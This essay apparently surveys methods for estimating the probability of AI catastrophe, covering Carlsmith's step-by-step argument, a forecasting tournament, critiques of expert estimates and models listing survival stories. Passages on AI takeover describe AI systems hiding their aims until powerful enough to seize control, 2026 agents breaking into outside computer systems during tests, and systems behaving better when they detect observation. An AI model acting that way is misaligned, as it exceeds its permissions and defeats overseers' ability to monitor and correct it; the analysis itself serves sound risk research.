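
If we assume that such systems will exist, which is Carlsmith's first step, the product rises only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. If we also treat the second step as certain, which is easier now that companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out tasks, it rises to 9.9 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in steps 3 to 5, for which Carlsmith had no records to count. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from 0.1 to 40 percent. He also found that his central estimate varied with his mood, between about 1 and 10 percent.

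### How the way the steps are divided affects the answer

Critics say estimates like this depend on how the author divides the argument into steps, a problem they call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Someone who never goes above 80 percent can get at most 51 percent from three steps and 26 percent from six, even for a conclusion that is almost sure to be true. People may also find it hard to imagine a world in which the first three steps have happened, and so rate the fourth as if they hadn't. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps were false.

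Carlsmith discussed the fallacy with readers of his Effective Altruism Forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. One reader argued that someone who carefully studies a true claim should not end up about 95 percent confident that it is false. But events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 5 percent chance still happen about once in 20 times. Another reader pointed out that good forecasters often break questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events when they forget how much has to happen first.

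Carlsmith replied that leaving an argument undivided can hide how many things must go wrong. He also tried a version with three steps, whose probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent multiply to 4.6 percent. This is a weak check because he chose them to be consistent with his original six. His answer to the problem of false steps is more useful. He thought that cases in which step 2 or 3 was false made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 percent instead of 5.

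*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different objection, that Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen but could have asked what has to go right for the world to become safe. If a catastrophe requires five failures, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, its probability is 33 percent. If safety instead requires five successes, each also 80 percent likely given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is 67 percent. Reluctance to call any step certain therefore lowers the estimated risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

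The right estimate depends on whether advanced AI is more like an airliner or a new computer program, a comparison from *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*. An airliner usually crashes only if several things fail together, whereas a new program usually fails the first time someone runs it, and often has a second bug that would have made it fail even without the first. If AI is like the program, our ignorance is no reason for optimism. Someone whose reasoning gives a 99 percent chance of disaster might allow for errors in that reasoning and still estimate 90 percent.

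Readers objected that this assumes, without settling the dispute, that AGI will be an agent with its own long-term plans and that people will get only one attempt at controlling it. Developers have had many attempts with weaker systems, as aircraft engineers had with early aeroplanes. That experience makes a catastrophe less likely only if what works on weaker systems also works on systems capable of taking power.

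### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagreed about such questions could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They worked on 59 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters. The organizers then merged specialist teams with superforecaster teams, and the members debated again and revised their answers. Participants could win money for persuasive explanations and for predicting each other's long-range forecasts.

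According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind this design was that specialists would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill with probabilities, and the two groups would agree on good estimates. But the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months.

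The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter put the risk at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more.

Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap between the groups. In a later survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that AGI, or AI with comparable effects, would exist by 2070. That is still a third of the AI specialists' 3 percent, even though the specialists' figure included the chance that AGI would not arrive in time. The groups must therefore also have disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be.

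The tournament had weaknesses that may have affected both groups. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The background reading listed seven earlier forecasts of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 percent, which may have drawn some answers towards that number. One participant complained that 59 questions left too little time for the main disputes, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as another round of hype. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

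### Is disagreement wider for AI than for known weapons?

The same people also forecast extinction from nuclear war and engineered pathogens, so we can check whether they disagreed more about the technology that did not yet exist. The table compares their medians with Toby Ord's estimates from his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists, extinction by 2100 | Specialists' median divided by superforecasters' | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
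|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 3% |

The gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates was widest for AI in percentage points, at 2.6, compared with 1 for engineered pathogens and 0.5 for nuclear war. The gap as a ratio was about the same for AI and nuclear war, and far wider for engineered pathogens. Ratios show how differently people judge a danger, but a government comparing the expected number of deaths would care more about the difference in percentage points.

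Estimates also varied widely within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of their nuclear estimates were closer together, around 1 in 1,000, though one was 1 in a trillion. The nuclear specialists, however, disagreed with each other slightly more about nuclear war than about AI. Because there were only 14 of them, their median nuclear estimate is uncertain. An outside analysis of the individual answers puts it at 3 percent rather than 0.55 percent, which would be 40 times the superforecasters' median.

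So people can agree that a weapon exists and still disagree about how likely it is to cause extinction, because that depends on how a war would spread and how survivors would cope with its effects, which nobody has seen. Forecasters in the tournament were also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear war and 2.1 percent for AI. But the same group thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone.

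The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Ord's estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 percent. His estimate for AI, however, is 26 times theirs. Some of that difference comes from Ord's definition, which counts any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including one in which people survive but never regain control. AI seems more likely than nuclear war to cause that kind of catastrophe.

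The form of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It fell to less than one in ten million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events. The specialists and superforecasters had far more time to think, but they also lacked experience of extinctions to check their estimates against.

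### Can a track record show who is right?

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had performed about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that people's accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. Specialists who were worried about AI and those who were not had made similar short-range forecasts. So the results from the first three years gave little reason to prefer either side's view of 2100.

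The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. This often happens because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Taking the median helps less if most people make the same mistake, and nobody can check whether they have when the event has never happened.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

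1. The forecaster could count past cases. People have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these says anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
2. The forecaster could calculate the probability from a model. Some models estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that leaves out the question of control.
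3. The forecaster could rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations from the tournament and found speculation of a kind that anyone could produce. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster, and kill everyone by accident.

They object to using the numbers in public policy but not to making the estimates. A government that restricts what people may do has to be able to explain why, and people who disagree don't have to accept "an expert feels it is 10 percent likely" as an explanation. Most estimates of the probability of nuclear war would fail this standard too. Hellman's, for example, came from a single crisis and the conflicting memories of its participants.

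A forecaster who can't explain a number might still deserve trust after doing well on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show why this works badly for rare events. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1 percent and so exaggerates every rarer event. If we write ε for this floor of 0.01, G's average penalty is higher than F's by:

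logarithmic score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.0000003

Luck affects scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99 percent of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 would be enough, because about 5 of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 10. A test designed to detect exaggeration of rare events could therefore work, but it would have to use events such as industrial accidents or bank failures,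 and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to AI catastrophe.

They also suspect that forecasters are more likely to exaggerate the risk than to understate it. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting them. They add that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes tiny probabilities, which gives someone with a wide range in mind a reason to report a number near the top of it. This last argument is weaker, because someone who finds 1 in a million and 10 percent equally plausible gets the best expected score by stating their average, about 5 percent. That is also the fair price for a bet, so the scoring rule has not inflated it.

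Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons forecasters might understate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that it is hard to see how they can be confident about that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

### The case for stating numbers anyway

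Forecasters have answered that numbers show disagreements more clearly than words. If one person calls a risk "negligible" and another calls it "serious", we can't tell how far apart they are. Numbers also show how each person expects to react to new events.

For example, suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1 in a million and a worried person gives it 10 percent. Both agree that they would be more worried if an attack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives the attack an 80 percent chance, so it would not surprise them much, and they would raise their estimate only to 10.2 percent.

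Defenders of forecasting have used this example, which contains a mistake that helps their case. The sceptic gives a 1 percent chance of an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack would cause a catastrophe. Together these imply at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the sceptic's original figure of 1 in a million. The sceptic has to change one of the three numbers, and we could not have found the contradiction if the sceptic had used only words.

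Numerical forecasts can also show how opinion changes with events. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, the forecasts gave readers a better summary than the confident press articles on why an invasion would not happen.

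But the forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border, and nearly everyone agreed that more troops made an invasion more likely. People who disagree about AI often also disagree about what an observation means.

### When the evidence fits both theories

A *canonical probability* is one on which all reasonable scientific frameworks converge, given the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical. Astronomers may start with different guesses, but they agree on the laws of motion, so new measurements of its position bring their estimates closer together. This works even for an asteroid larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids for a similar reason. Scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones, and they can use physics to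 work out what size would cause a global disaster.

According to an argument from February 2026, the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical. Suppose that under one theory, AI systems will hide their aims until they are powerful enough to take over, and under another, companies, laws and competition will keep them under control. If both theories give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, the likelihood ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, people's odds between the two theories stay where they started, however much of this evidence they collect.

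One person might put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. If both saw evidence that was 10,000 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not, their estimates would rise to 99.9 and 91 percent, and they would largely agree. Their estimates would remain a hundredfold apart if the evidence was equally likely either way.

Years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about which forecast is more accurate. In the tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 0.02 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.0001 percent. The corresponding probabilities of survival are 99.98 percent and 99.9999 percent, so survival through the end of the decade would favor the superforecaster's forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002.

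More evidence can even push people's estimates further apart when they all apply Bayes' rule correctly. If a new AI system finds thousands of security flaws in software, one person may raise their probability of catastrophe because they think the system could break into almost anything. Another may lower theirs because they think it will help people repair their software before anyone attacks it.

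Critics reply that people do have evidence that separates the theories. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe relies on beliefs about how training works, how companies compete and how governments respond, which other people can check today. An intelligent species whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still work out what a moon-sized one would do. Defenders of the argument answer that the species would already agree on the physics of meteors, whereas people arguing about AI disagree about which mechanism matters.

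Both sides are partly right. The tournament's participants still disagreed widely after four months of discussion and cash prizes, which is good evidence that the probability is not canonical *now*. But the likelihood ratio is 1 only if the theories have made identical predictions, and few theories about AI have. Carlsmith's third step, for example, depends partly on whether training can remove a system's tendency to seek power, which researchers can study in existing systems. Two theories may both fit the past because their supporters adjusted them after seeing it, but a theory that gave an observation a high probability in advance deserves more credit than one changed to fit it.

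A second version of the argument concerns the word "permanent". Nobody could observe that humanity had lost control forever, because it might always recover later. A simulation that stopped after a million years would misclassify any future in which people recovered the year after. This is a problem for settling bets, but the event can still have a probability. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and plays against an opponent with unlimited money, winning £1 with probability 0.6 in each round and otherwise losing £1. His chance of eventually going broke is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so there is a one in three chance that he never does, even though no number of rounds could prove that he never will. We can calculate this because we know the odds of each round. People disagree about the equivalent odds for AI, which is the first problem again.

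The best way to narrow the disagreement is to agree on warning signs before they appear. People with rival theories might agree, for instance, that an AI system would have to illegally obtain, say, $100 million worth of computing power before it could take over. They would also have to agree on roughly how much seeing this happen should raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Each year would then bring their estimates closer together, whether or not the warning sign appeared.

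### The rogue agents of 2026 as near misses

In 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that some of their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, including breaking into outside organizations' computer systems. We might hope to learn about AI catastrophe from these actions, as analysts of nuclear war do from near misses.

The events are relevant to Carlsmith's estimate because they show that agents already in use could act against their developers' wishes, and that the developers had failed to prevent it. But his fourth step requires systems to seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and these incidents fell far short of that. Some of the agents were taking tests of their hacking skills. An agent that breaks into the wrong computer to do better on such a test has ignored a limit, but it is not necessarily seeking lasting power over people. That distinction may not matter much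 if a more capable agent would take control of much more for the same reason.

We also know much less about how an AI incident could have led to catastrophe than about how a nuclear incident could have. In the Soviet submarine incident of 1962, the crew had a nuclear weapon, and everyone knew what it could do. An AI agent that has broken into a company's network would need to take many more steps to gain permanent control of humanity, and there is no agreed list of those steps. Hellman could at least estimate how likely the submarine's crew had been to fire, but a similar estimate for an AI incident would depend almost entirely on the theory held by the person making it.

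The incidents may nevertheless have narrowed the disagreement, because they should have surprised some people more than others. Here are two invented examples:

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe before the incidents | 10% | 0.1% |
| Probability of such incidents if a catastrophe is coming | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of such incidents if it is not | 75% | 5% |
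| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 10 |
| Probability of catastrophe after the incidents | 12% | 1% |

The worried person expected early AI agents to misbehave whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the incidents barely change that person's estimate. The sceptic thought agents would almost never misbehave unless AI was dangerous, so the sceptic's estimate rises much more. Their estimates were a hundredfold apart and are now about twelvefold apart. A sceptic who had always expected buggy software to do strange things could reasonably keep almost the same estimate.

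The same incidents could also make a catastrophe less likely by warning people. Carlsmith doubted his fourth step partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt precautions. Someone could therefore raise the third probability in his chain because agents have misbehaved, and lower the fourth or fifth because companies and governments have been warned. Whether the product of the probabilities rises or falls depends on how they respond.

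A count of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how many times companies had run their agents. Ten break-ins in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than ten in a billion. As companies use more agents, the number of incidents can rise even if each agent is becoming safer. Better monitoring can also raise the count, because people will notice incidents they would have missed before. Outsiders learn only about the incidents that companies report. The early-warning records that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear war had fewer of these problems, because the same military command had recorded false alarms from the same kind of system for several years.

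Companies could make later incidents more informative by publishing the number of runs, the safeguards in place and how long each unauthorized action lasted before anyone noticed. Worried people and sceptics could then write down how often they expect such actions from the next, more capable systems under the same safeguards, and agree on what the results would mean. If the rate kept rising while developers tried hard to lower it, sceptics would have agreed in advance to count this as evidence for Carlsmith's third step. A steady fall would count against that step, unless the systems had learned to detect when people were watching and behave better then. Researchers would have to test for this by comparing the systems' behaviour with and without signs that they are being observed, and the two sides should also agree beforehand on how to interpret that comparison.

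## Possibilities nobody has listed

People can agree on warning signs only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If a list covers every possible outcome and only one of them can happen, the probabilities must add up to one. If the list leaves out a real possibility and the probabilities still add up to one, at least one of them is too high. Adding a last entry for everything else, which philosophers call a *catch-all*, makes the list complete, but it is hard to justify giving that entry any particular probability.

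### Why "something else" has no obvious probability

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Astronomers suggested that the cause might be an undiscovered planet or a ring of dust near the Sun. The explanation was general relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1915 and no astronomer in 1859 could have listed as a possibility.

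Suppose an astronomer of the time gave the planet 60 percent, the dust 30 percent and "something else" 10 percent. The astronomer then finds that Venus shows no clear drift of the same kind, and judges that this had a 50 percent chance if there is a planet and a 20 percent chance if there is dust. Multiplying gives 0.30 for the planet and 0.06 for the dust, so the planet is now five times as likely as the dust. To find the probability of the planet itself, the astronomer also needs x, the chance of the same observation if the explanation is something else:

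P(planet | observation) = 0.30 / (0.36 + 0.10x)

The answer is 83 percent if x is 0 and 65 percent if x is 1. Nobody can work out x, because "something else" is not a theory and makes no predictions about Venus. The astronomer can therefore use evidence to compare the listed explanations, but not to determine how likely any of them is.

The starting figure of 10 percent is no easier to defend. It is what remains after the first two entries get 60 and 30 percent, but the astronomer could choose those figures only after deciding how complete the list was. People also judge completeness badly. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various faults stop a car from starting. When the researchers left several major faults off the list, people should have moved the full probability of those faults to "all other problems",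 but even experienced mechanics moved only a small part of it.

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have proposed leaving the catch-all without a probability. The astronomer would then say only that if the cause is a planet or dust, the chance of a planet is two thirds. But somebody deciding whether to pay for a search also needs to know how likely it is that the cause is one of those two.

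### When a new possibility turns up

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people who know some possibilities escape them can hold a reasonable belief about whether one of these will happen, based on how often similar situations have surprised them. Although people cannot choose which possibilities escape them, and are surprised when they discover one, they learn which situations tend to surprise them. A traveller expects more surprises in an unfamiliar country than on the way to work, without being able to name any of them. Applying this to an undiscovered technology requires deciding which situations are similar, which is the reference class problem again.

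Once somebody names a new possibility, the old probabilities have to make room for it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the ratios among the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose an engineer thinks that a power cut had a 60 percent chance of coming from a storm and a 40 percent chance of coming from worn equipment. A colleague mentions a cyberattack, which the engineer had not considered and now gives 20 percent. The other two have to share the remaining 80 percent in the old ratio of 3 to 2:

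| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 60% | 48% |
| Worn equipment | 40% | 32% |
| Cyberattack | Not considered | 20% |

The rule seems right here because hearing about cyberattacks tells the engineer nothing about whether storms are more common than worn equipment.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not generally require the relative probabilities of known possibilities to stay the same when a new possibility is added. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are probably having an affair rather than just being friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. The affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, although you had considered both from the start.

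An example with invented numbers shows why the ratio changes. Suppose that before the visit you thought there was a 10 percent chance they were having an affair. You also thought a secret visit had a 36 percent chance if they were having an affair and a 1 percent chance if they were friends. After the visit, the odds of an affair are 0.10 × 0.36 to 0.90 × 0.01, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent. Then you think of the party, realize that friends had more reason to meet secretly than you had supposed, and raise the 1 percent to 12 percent. The odds become 0.10 × 0.36 to 0.90 × 0.12, or 1 to 3, and the probability of an affair falls to 25 percent.

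The discovery of fission had a similar effect. Before December 1938, physicists could already ask whether any element would sustain a chain reaction, and Leo Szilard had been considering both answers for five years. Fission was a way for the answer to be yes, so its discovery changed the odds of the existing answers without adding a third. A new idea about how AI works could likewise change someone's estimate of the probability that people will lose control of it.

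### Estimating the unseen from what has appeared once

There is one situation in which people can measure how incomplete their list is. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken German codes during the war. If n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in N observations, the *Good–Turing estimate* is:

P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

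To see why, we can add one more observation, making N + 1 in all. It is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among the N + 1. If the observations come in random order, each is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one is of a new kind is the expected number of kinds that appear once, divided by N + 1. When N is large, the share of the first N observations whose kind has appeared only once is a good estimate of this chance.

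Suppose a naturalist traps 500 moths belonging to 60 species, 20 of which turn up only once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 20/500, or 4 percent, which is also an estimate of the share of local moths that belong to species not yet caught. The naturalist can't tell from this estimate whether that 4 percent consists of two species or fifty.

Good and George Toulmin later extended the method to estimate how many new species would appear if a naturalist doubled the sample. Their estimate is the number of species seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Alexander Corbet's collection of Malayan butterflies had 118 species with one specimen, 74 with two and 44 with three. Continuing the sum up to species with 24 specimens gives an estimate of 75 new species. The method becomes unstable when the additional sample is much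 larger than the original, because the later terms grow quickly and alternate between positive and negative.

All of this requires many draws from a population that stays much the same, and agreement on what counts as a kind. Inventions meet neither condition. Each major invention changes which ones people can make next, and people don't agree on how to group them. If every invention is its own kind, each has appeared once, and the estimate gives a 100 percent chance that the next will be new, which is true by definition. If all inventions that can kill people count as one kind, the estimate is zero. Neither result helps estimate the danger from AGI.

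### Four ways to survive AI

The catch-all matters a great deal to the model of AI risk in *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. *AI Survival Stories* lists the ways humanity might escape destruction, whereas Carlsmith listed the steps that lead to disaster. The philosophers hope their approach will make optimists explain how people survive, instead of only criticizing stories about how they die.

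| Survival story | What saves humanity | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving, with a lot of money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Countries and companies are in a race, and each gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI |
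| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | Small risks build up over thousands of years |

Destruction requires all four to fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each story in turn, its probability is:

P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. An optimist who gives each story a 90 percent chance gets 1 in 10,000, and a pessimist who gives each a 10 percent chance gets about 66 percent. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only ninefold.

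Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story make 90 percent unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 percent. Anyone who gives the two plateaus an 80 percent chance between them would need to give alignment and oversight more than 75 percent between them to get below 5 percent. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not a future in which AI merely holds political power. Their figures cover a few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable with estimates for this century.

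### A fifth story, and perhaps a ninth

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that humanity might also survive because many powerful AI systems would stop one another from taking over. Similarly, no human being has destroyed humanity so far because no single person is able to. The model fits this case badly because in it the AI systems have not reached a plateau, they may not be aligned, and people may no longer be overseeing them.

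More generally, if the list of survival stories is incomplete but the four estimates are right, their product is an upper bound on the chance of destruction. A list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, because leaving one out makes the total too low. Dung proposes using both kinds of list to get a range. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the estimates are inconsistent. For example, someone who accepted Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10 percent could not also give each of the four survival stories an even chance, since that would put the upper bound at about 6 percent, provided that both figures covered the same kind of catastrophe.

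The upper bound is less reliable than it sounds, because estimating the chance that oversight will work requires imagining what AI systems might try. If they could escape in ways nobody has thought of, that estimate will be too high and the product too low. An incomplete list can therefore make the product too high or too low.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound and agree to add Dung's case as a fifth story. But they doubt that the remaining error is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

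We can trust a list of reasons why guests miss parties because guests have missed a great many parties. Most of the reasons have come up repeatedly, so by the Good–Turing estimate the next absence is unlikely to have a new one. Nobody has a large enough record of species surviving the arrival of something more capable than themselves to show which reasons for survival keep recurring.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises the more basic difficulty that we do not know all the ways things could turn out, which he calls *state-space uncertainty*. Cappelen and colleagues had suggested that readers could add an entry for "other survival stories". Grossi tries giving this entry a 50 percent chance, which halves the probability of destruction from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. If we then discover that the entry contains four separate stories, each with a 50 percent chance, the probability becomes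 6.25 percent × 0.5⁴, or about 0.39 percent. Following the philosopher Abner Shimony, he concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the entry a probability or even a range.

Grossi could avoid the fall from 3.125 to 0.39 percent by keeping the 50 percent for the whole entry and dividing it among the four stories. But finding four distinct ways to survive might be a good reason to become more hopeful. To tell which response is right, we would need to know what the stories are and whether they would tend to fail together, which we cannot know while the contents of the catch-all are unspecified.

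Grossi separates this from *option uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. For example, an attempt to ban AI research might fail and leave people worse off than if they had never tried, because research would lose funding, powerful AI would arrive anyway, and people would have only outdated methods for controlling it. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research and left countries running older, less safe reactors.

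Once analysts notice this kind of uncertainty, they can include it in the calculation, unlike the contents of a catch-all. Suppose oversight has a 50 percent chance of working if nobody tries for a ban, but only 30 percent after a failed attempt. If each of the other three stories has a 50 percent chance, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent in the first case and 8.75 percent in the second. An analyst can estimate how likely each case is and take the weighted average.

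Grossi also thinks that the 6.25 percent is too low even without any new stories, because people will probably use AI to oversee AI, and some methods of oversight will then work only if alignment has succeeded. Removing half of the methods cuts the chance of oversight from 50 to 25 percent and raises the probability of destruction to 9.4 percent. However, Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance of oversight *given that alignment has failed*. A careful person would have allowed for the lost methods before answering 50 percent, so this is more a common mistake in using the formula than a fault in the formula.

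### Writing disasters and pricing them

If a catch-all cannot have a probability, people might at least shrink it by identifying more of the possibilities it contains. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends building scenarios that show how a hazard could cause harm, and estimating the likelihood of each. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose an institution that would do this repeatedly.

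They use as their model an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one round, insurers had to imagine a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carried the contamination about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers then estimated what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

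For AI, one group would write detailed scenarios like this. Separate underwriters, the people who set prices for insurers, would estimate how often each scenario might occur and how much it would cost. An agency would combine and publish the results, then the process would repeat with a new scenario. If the underwriters expect a scenario once in 1,000 years and put the loss at $50 billion, it adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst who relies only on past events has a 20 percent chance of thinking of that scenario, their estimate would be too low by an average of $40 million a year.

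The scenario writers and the underwriters are separate groups so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A writer who wants a scenario to be vivid may come to believe in it, but an underwriter can still decide that it will almost never happen. Each scenario also has turning points, such as a dangerous request that an AI system's developer could have noticed. People can use these to look for precautions even if they distrust the underwriters' price.

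The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent for the prices than it appears, because it asked insurers mainly for the size of the loss, not the probability of the attack. Insurers know what buildings cost and have paid for damaged ones, but they have no comparable experience with the frequency of AI disasters. Underwriters also normally learn that they have charged too little when claims arrive, but they would learn that the price of an imagined disaster was wrong only if it happened. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this. They allow for random mistakes, but in that part of their model they assume that the mistakes average out to zero. If underwriters instead shared a bias, the $40 million in the example might not be missing.

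The process also doesn't settle how large the catch-all should be. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that "God alone knows". Each new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, but their model doesn't estimate how much remains in the third. They warn that people who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident about the rest. Publishing scenarios could increase the risk if an AI system with harmful aims learned which actions people were watching for and chose a different one.

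Organizers could get some idea of how much remains unlisted by having several teams write scenarios without consulting each other. If 10 teams produced 200 scenarios in total, counting repeats, and 120 appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be a 60 percent chance that the next scenario was new, and it would be far too early to stop. If nearly all of them appeared more than once, the teams would be running out of new ideas. But the teams might all have read the same novels and papers, so AI might still be able to do things that none of them would think of.

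### The list of ways to start a nuclear war

Analysts of nuclear war also have an incomplete list. The National Academies committee that grouped the routes to war into seven classes said there could be others. With nuclear weapons, though, decades of crises and false alarms have given people chances to find the missing routes.

| Year | What set off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1960 | An American radar in Greenland detected the rising Moon |
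| 1979 | A training exercise appeared on live American warning screens |
| 1980 | A computer chip failed in the American warning system |
| 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles |
| 1995 | Russian radar tracked a Norwegian research rocket |

All five of these well-known alarms had different causes. If we treat each cause as a kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new cause is 5/5, so we should expect the next serious alarm to have a cause that is not in the table. Under the committee's classes, all five belong to the route in which leaders believe a false warning. No class has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new class is zero. Five cases are far too few for a reliable figure, and these are famous partly because their causes were strange. Still, they suggest that analysts know the broad routes much better than the particular faults.

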